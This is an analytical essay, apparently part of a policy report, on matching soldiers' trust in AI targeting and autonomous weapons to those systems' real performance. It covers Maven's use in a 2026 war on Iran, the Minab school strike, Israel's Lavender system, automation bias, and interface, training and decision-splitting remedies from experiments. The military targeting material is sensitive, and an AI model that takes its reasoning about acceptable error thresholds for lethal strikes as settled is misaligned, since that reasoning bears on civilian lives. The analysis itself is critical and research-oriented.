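The evidence that Maven speeds up this work is fairly good. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold reduction in time, but the assessment that CSIS quotes describes a hundredfold reduction in staff. These are different claims, because a team can use fewer people without spending less time on each target.

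In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day. The totals do not show how many of the targets Maven found and how many it only helped to manage.

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show that people checked the targets carelessly. Many people can review targets at once, and the military probably chose many of the targets before the war began.

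Faster targeting need not mean less thought. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a 100-minute job would include three minutes of analysis. If software cut the gathering from 97 minutes to seven, the job would take ten minutes and still include three minutes of analysis. But an analyst who gathers data by hand may notice contradictions, and a commander may use the time saved to demand more targets rather than better checks.

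CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can easily validate the AI's labels. This is a reasonable account of what the design allows, but it isn't evidence that users under pressure did validate the labels, and CSIS gives no error rates from the war.

### The school in Minab

The White House claimed that all of the targets were legitimate. *The New York Times* and other outlets reported that strikes had destroyed civilian buildings, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. In the worst known case, on 28 February, the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 170 people died, most of them children.

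The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* also reports that outdated intelligence was probably to blame, and treats the case as an example of people blaming AI without evidence that it was used. Democrats in Congress called for an investigation into whether Maven played a part.

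Klare calls AI's role unclear, but reports that a preliminary assessment by Central Command found the school had also been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. If that is correct, AI played some part, though the account does not show whether better supervision would have caught the mistake.

"Human error" and overreliance on AI could both apply here. Suppose Maven displayed the old military label, and an analyst accepted it without opening a recent satellite image that showed a playground. The data would be wrong because somebody had failed to update it, and the analyst would also have relied too much on Maven. If the analyst had no recent image, or had orders not to spend time looking for one, the explanation would be different. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

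Some of the criticism also uses "automation bias" too loosely. Klare applies the term to increased reliance on AI targeting in general, whether or not the system's performance justifies that reliance. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House makes the more specific claim that human approval could become "a mere formality". Records of reviewers' decisions could test that prediction.

### Lavender in Gaza

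The same argument arose earlier over Lavender, a system with information on thousands of Palestinians that Israel used to produce targets in Gaza. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats a report that intelligence officers at times spent just 20 seconds verifying a target before authorising a strike. It also quotes Amaral as saying Lavender made errors in 10% of cases.

The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024, denying that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

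Kahn and colleagues also call the reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. They make this point in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so it casts doubt on the 20-second figure but does not refute it.

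Both accounts could be partly true, since a commander can accept weak evidence and also leave officers little time to check it. But the standard of evidence a commander sets can matter more than how carefully officers check. Suppose software lists suspected fighters, and a commander sets the confidence score required to list someone. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
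|---|---|---|
| People listed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share listed wrongly | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong targets approved if officers approve everyone | 25 | 200 |
| Wrong targets approved if officers catch half of the errors | About 12 | 100 |

Officers who catch half of the errors under the loose threshold still approve four times as many wrong targets as officers who check nothing under the strict threshold. Someone who looked only at the officers would judge the first group more careful and miss that the choice of threshold caused most of the harm.

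The 10% figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It could describe the software's list before anyone checked it or the targets that officers approved, and it would depend on the threshold used at the time. A commander who knew the rate and accepted it could be criticized for putting too little value on the lives of people listed by mistake, but not for overtrusting the software.

### Bias or orders

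An officer who approves nearly every target may believe the software too readily, or may doubt it but approve targets anyway because of a quota, a limit of 30 seconds per case, or a superior who asks for reasons only when somebody rejects a recommendation. In the second case, the officer relies on the machine without trusting it, and training the officer to be more sceptical would do little to change the list of approved targets.

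Individual bias is the better explanation when people have time, contrary evidence and freedom to disagree, but still follow wrong advice. This explanation fits the students in Skitka's flight simulator and the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning, because nobody had ordered either group to comply.

Organisational pressure is more likely to be the cause when everyone in a unit behaves the same way and changes together after a new order. The Patriot crews in Iraq had learned from the Army to trust their system. Kahn argues that armed forces could manage the risks of AI better than companies do, because testing, doctrine and training give them unusual control over how their members use machines. However, an army with that control can also make overreliance routine.

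The two causes can also reinforce each other. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the need for speed could lead officers to delegate decisions to systems they know make mistakes. An officer who delegates to a system for months without hearing of an error may start to trust it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that, as such tools become normal across a military, speed may displace human consideration.

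A military could separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. If the same analysts reject more bad targets when they have five minutes instead of one, time pressure was part of the problem. If they have extra time, no quota and protection from blame but still reject no more, the cause is more likely to be their trust in the system or their ability to spot errors. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) argues that a binding international agreement is unlikely soon, but that militaries have their own interest in writing rules for AI, which could limit overreliance and so reduce strikes on the wrong targets. Such rules would need to cover the commanders who set deadlines and thresholds as well as the people who review targets.

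### The missing numbers

Outsiders would need to know how often reviewers reject a system's recommendations, how often the system and the reviewers are wrong, and how long each review takes. None of these figures is enough alone.

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers reject 50, an override rate of 5%. If all 50 were wrong targets, the reviewers caught half of the errors. If they rejected targets at random, they caught only about five. The override rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the review added delay without reducing the share of wrong targets among those approved.

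Review times have a similar weakness. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a radar already identified by several other sources is still in place, but it is unlikely to be enough to establish that a man is a fighter and that no family is at home with him. An average over both kinds of target would hide this difference, so observers would need separate times for each.

Error rates are the hardest data to obtain, even for the military. When Auto GCAS saves a pilot, the pilot and everyone who watches the recording know that it worked. But an analyst who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out, because nobody may visit the site or know who was inside. Operators of targeting software can therefore grow more confident in it over hundreds of strikes without learning how many were mistakes.

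The CSIS and Klare accounts of Maven's use in Iran give numbers of targets but no override rates, error rates or review times. For Lavender, the public has a disputed review time and an error rate whose meaning is unclear. Militaries have some good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit knowledge of when a system fails. That is a weaker reason to withhold the figures from investigators with security clearance. They could compare what Maven displayed about the school in Minab with what its reviewers opened and how long they had.

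## Ways to match trust to performance

When crews trust a machine too much or too little, an army can retrain them, change what the machine shows them, slow their decisions, or change which decisions they make. A remedy improves calibration only if it widens the gap between how often crews follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If it makes them follow more of both, or less of both, it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

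Most trials have used civilians and low-stakes tasks, so they are better evidence of how a remedy works than of how much it would help a crew in combat.

### Training

Telling people that a machine can err is easy but seems to have little effect. The students in Skitka's study knew their computer aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Letting people experience a system's errors looks more promising. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnoses. The study was too small to show how many wrong decisions the extra checking would prevent.

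Rare failures are hard to train for because a trainee may never meet one in realistic practice. An instructor can add extra failures, but the trainee may then conclude that they are common. People who have seen a machine err sometimes stop using it even when it performs better than they do. Trainees therefore need to know the true failure rate as well as what a failure looks like. Webb and Hunt also suggest briefing teams on where a particular robot is likely to fail, which is more useful than a general warning because people then know which outputs to check.

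Feedback alone may not be enough to match people's trust in an AI to its performance. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers told participants that these probabilities were accurate and showed them the correct answer after each judgement, but participants' accuracy hardly improved over 30 or 40 statements.

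Their main problem was overconfidence in themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Ma and colleagues (2024), as described by Henrique and Santos, concluded that people need accurate confidence in their own judgement before they can rely on AI appropriately. A military course might therefore score trainees on how well they know both their own accuracy and the machine's. Agarwal and colleagues did not test such a course.

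### Displays

Unlike a general reputation for accuracy, a confidence figure for each output can show people which outputs to doubt. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI and 72.3% when they saw its probability for each statement. A display with only three possible probabilities (24%, 57% and 81%) did just as well, at 72.5%. A display that shows only low, medium or high confidence may therefore work nearly as well for a busy operator as one with exact probabilities.

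That comparison is between a probability and no advice, so it doesn't isolate the value of showing confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) came closer to isolating it and found, according to Henrique and Santos, that displaying an AI's confidence improved calibration but not performance. One likely reason is that knowing a machine is unsure helps only people who have another way to find the answer.

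The figure must also be accurate. Agarwal and colleagues grouped statements with similar GPT-4o scores and replaced each raw score with the share of statements in its group that were actually true. This correction is simple, but it relied on a database of 41,969 statements with known answers. To do the same, an army would need many past cases in which somebody had established what the target really was.

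The correction can also go out of date. Designers can repeat it when conditions change slowly, but an enemy might adopt new camouflage overnight. The display would still show "90%" for a system that was now right 60% of the time, and would mislead a crew that had learned to use the figure properly.

Henrique and Santos propose software that indicates, case by case, whose opinion to trust. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from past rewards which choice works best in which circumstances. On data from three earlier studies, following the indicator would have raised rewards by 10% to 38%. But they tested it only on past decisions, and a live user might ignore the indicator or trust it too much. The algorithm also can't learn from a strike unless someone finds out who was killed.

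Other interfaces show what a machine is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested three levels of this information. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and software recommended a first- and second-choice plan for each mission. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions. As the display showed more, participants performed better, trusted the software more, and took no longer to respond.

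This result is encouraging because the task resembles military work. But the software's errors came from failing to account for outside information, such as the commander's intent, so participants who understood its reasoning could see what was missing. Displaying the reasoning clearly would help less if a sensor had misidentified a school bus as a missile launcher.

### Explanations

An explanation can give people evidence to check, or it can just make an AI's recommendation more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. Agarwal and colleagues cite this experiment and one by Green and Chen (2019) as evidence that explanations have little overall effect on accuracy.

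People can accept wrong advice more often and still make better decisions overall. Suppose people answering yes-or-no questions accept 70% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by 10 percentage points. They will make better decisions overall if the system is right more than half the time.

| How often the system is right | Correct decisions without the explanation | Correct decisions with it |
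|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 40% | 64% | 62% |

The explanation has the same effect as an order to trust the system more, which helps when the system is good and does harm when it is bad. In a trial that used only the good system, the explanation would seem to work even though people had become no better at telling right advice from wrong. The Israeli military personnel who rejected less advice when their system gave explanations may also have trusted it more without judging its advice any better. Researchers would need to compare their responses to good and bad recommendations to find out.

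An explanation is more useful if it tells people something they can test. For example, if the Patriot system had listed the reasons for its classification, the crew that shot down the Tornado might have seen that it had already counted the missing identification reply. But nobody has shown that a crew with a minute to decide would read such a list.

### Friction

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people: making them answer before they saw the AI's advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

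A military that chose software based on which version users liked might therefore reject the safest one. Users might also get around the delay, for example by typing any answer to reach the advice. Giving a first answer helps only if the person has tried to work it out.

Withholding good advice can make people less accurate, even if they work harder without it. In the fact-checking experiment, people who didn't see the AI's probabilities spent about 48 seconds on each statement, compared with 45 for those who did, and used outside sources slightly more often, but they were still less accurate. This is a reason to delay good advice rather than withhold it.

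Whether there is time for more checking depends on the decision. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the 2026 war against Iran. Five more minutes of checking for each would take about 28 hours of work a day, or four people on eight-hour shifts. That is a small amount of work for a planned bombing campaign. A Patriot crew has only a few seconds to veto an automatic launch, so the extra checks have to come earlier, when someone decides whether to use the automatic mode.

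### Repairing trust after an error

When a machine makes a mistake, its designers can have it apologise, deny fault, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt describe a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert that found mixed results for all four methods, with none clearly the best. Apologies worked better soon after the error than later, and explanations worked less well after serious errors. Promises had no consistent effect of their own.

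A more basic problem is that these methods, such as apologies, can raise trust without making the machine any better, so they improve calibration only if people had lost too much trust. If a drone misidentifies a target because its camera is faulty, the crew should trust it less until somebody repairs the camera. Demonstrated improvement is a sounder basis for trust. Webb and Hunt cite Guo and Yang (2021), who found that trust grew as people watched a robot complete its tasks. If failures are rare, though, a long run of successes may show only that the conditions for failure haven't come up again.

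Webb and Hunt studied how trust changes during a mission by having 22 people each carry out a search exercise with two small wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres. In some runs, the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. One participant whose robot had not come to help said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that software could use such signs to detect falling trust without stopping people to fill in a form.

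Webb and Hunt propose keeping trust sufficient for the task at hand instead of constantly repairing it. Before a mission, the team would agree on when a robot may act alone. For example, a slow robot mapping an empty building might have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand control back to a person. People could also receive timely warnings when a task may be too hard for the robot.

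This is better than repairing trust by default, because it allows for the possibility that the robot really is unreliable. But Webb and Hunt also suggest that a robot might start trust repair when its human teammates watch it more closely or override it more often. That could undo the advantage, because sensible people do the same when a machine has started to fail. The system would need evidence that it was still performing well before it tried to win back their trust.

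When a robot hands back control, a person who has been doing other work may need time to understand the situation. If the handover comes at the last moment, that person becomes responsible without having a real chance to act.

### Dividing the decisions

Agarwal and colleagues found that changing who decides could work better than changing how people respond to advice. Their method uses V(x), the probability that a person correctly judges whether a statement is true after the AI reports a probability *x* that it is. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide whenever that probability is higher than V(x).

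They estimated V(x) from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. These are the predictions for three of the AI's reported probabilities:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person decides, knowing that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure, because only they could search for evidence. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to let people decide the rest.

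About 2,000 new participants then tested this policy against others.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise with its probability | 74.9% |

If the AI had decided every case, it would have scored about 73.3%. Dividing the cases between people and the AI therefore beat both the AI alone and people with its help, though by modest margins. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because an uncertain prediction gives them little information.

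Participants gave too little weight to the AI overall, more because they were overconfident in themselves than because they distrusted it. Using a statistical model of how people combined their own evidence with the AI's, the researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. Campaigns to make such people trust AI more would therefore do little to improve their accuracy.

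The diagnosis may differ for professionals. In an earlier study by Agarwal and others, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in themselves. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Officers could resemble either group, so an army would have to test its own officers before choosing a remedy.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, although this had only a small effect on the quality of their own evidence. Other experiments have found larger effects. In one by Dell'Acqua (2022), people worked so much harder with a less precise AI that their overall accuracy improved.

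The value of human help depends on how accurate the AI is. In August 2026, the researchers used their earlier estimates to predict how people would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of work would have people decide 14% of cases, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. No participants worked with the newer model, so these figures assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. If the figures are right, requiring a person to make every decision can make the decisions less accurate.

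### Whether this applies to lethal force

Fact-checkers lose the same amount whether they call a true statement false or a false one true. A commander doesn't. If killing the wrong person is 20 times as bad as missing a real target, a strike is justified only when the chance that the target is real exceeds

20 / (20 + 1) ≈ 95%

The number 20 is only an illustration, but any large difference in harm makes the 69% boundary from the fact-checking experiment far too low for an automatic attack. Agarwal and colleagues' method can account for unequal harms because it lets designers pursue goals other than accuracy, but it doesn't determine how many missed targets a civilian's life is worth.

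Fact-checkers also had to give an answer, whereas an officer with an uncertain target can often wait, look again or hold fire. When the AI was unsure, the fact-checkers were right less than two-thirds of the time, which was more accurate than the AI but far too unreliable a basis for killing someone. Militaries that leave uncertain cases to people should therefore also give them time and better evidence.

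The division could still be useful if software automatically removed objects from a list of possible targets when it was confident that they were civilian, and people decided every strike. A mistake by the software would usually let an enemy escape rather than kill a civilian. The same arrangement would be much riskier in missile defence, where failing to fire can kill the people the system protects.

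The method also works best when the person and the machine have different information. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). An analyst who sees only the video the software has already classified may repeat its mistake.

Several people can make the same mistake without any AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," Ramos writes. The platoon fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

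Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He argues that machines can tell objects apart in open sky or at sea, but that a street battle requires someone to judge intent. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. The distinction is sensible and fits the need for many similar cases with known answers. But Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, so an open setting alone does not make automatic fire safe.

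### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on developing the weapons.

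A presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered a further update by 3 September and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security called for tighter definitions. The requirements described here are those of the 2023 version.

The Department of Defense directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

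The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Their training must cover what the system can and can't do. These rules address faults that investigators found with Patriot, whose crews had not learned how to spot a false alarm. But the directive doesn't set a test of whether operators' trust matches the system's performance.

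Congress has considered going further. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee has also approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Guaranteeing human authority would not by itself prevent people from relying too heavily on these systems.

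### Guidebooks and the evidence soldiers want

CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for calibrated trust, published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons so that they are trustworthy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, recommends testing a system repeatedly throughout its life, including after the military has accepted it. It also recommends that testers try to defeat the system as an enemy would and certify it task by task.

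The September guidebook warns that opaque AI components perform unpredictably in situations nobody has tested. It also acknowledges that the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet "comprehensive or mature". That is a serious gap, because a tester can establish that a drone finds 95% of its targets without learning whether its crew will notice the ones it misses.

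The guidebook is also limited to systems that act physically. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it seems not to cover software such as Maven, which does not itself fly or fire.

Soldiers in the Armaments Center's survey asked for a record of success and failure on missions like theirs. Certification by task could provide this record, unlike a single overall score.

To be 95% confident that a system misidentifies friendly forces less than once in 100 encounters, testers would need 299 independent encounters without a mistake. For less than once in 1,000, they would need 2,995. They would have to repeat these tests in snow, under jamming and in any other condition that might change the result, and perhaps after each major software update. Simulations can supply some of these encounters, but only if the simulated errors resemble real ones.

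Soldiers should therefore see the number of trials and the conditions as well as the success rate.

### Calibrated trust or more trust

Official documents give some reason to think the Pentagon wants calibrated trust. It named a centre after the idea, and its guidebook tells testers to look for failures, even though finding them could lower trust. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". CSIS explains that controllability includes monitoring what a system does and correcting it, which could give operators a better basis for trust.

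Other evidence suggests a push for more trust, or at least more use. The same memorandum orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to legal and constitutional protections. The mission statement for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, quoted by Vincent, focuses on building uncrewed systems rapidly, cheaply and at scale, and the quoted passage does not mention whether crews will know when to rely on them.

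Wanting troops to use autonomous systems more can be reasonable. F-16 pilots who switched off their collision-avoidance system gave up protection that could have saved their lives, and greater trust made them safer. CSIS argues that caution also carries risks, because Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in combat. It wants American forces to experiment in their own exercises now and record where the systems fail. If the military acts on those records, the experiments could help match trust to performance while speeding up adoption.

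The documents seem to focus mainly on making machines trustworthy, on the assumption that suitable trust will follow. The experiments give reasons to doubt this. West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested, although its advice was no better. Official approval could have the same effect on a crew, which might trust a certified system in conditions that the certificate doesn't cover.

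A programme would show its commitment to calibration more clearly if it counted a justified fall in trust as a success. If tests showed that a drone often failed in fog, for example, its managers would check that crews had stopped relying on it in fog. A programme judged only by how many drones it fields, or how willing soldiers are to use them, would have little reason to check this.

One of the command's deadlines, in the memo that Vincent obtained, is 4 December 2026 for guidance to the services on robotics careers. That guidance could help, because specialists who stay with the same kind of machine for years would have more chance to learn where it fails than soldiers who change jobs as often as Patriot crews do.
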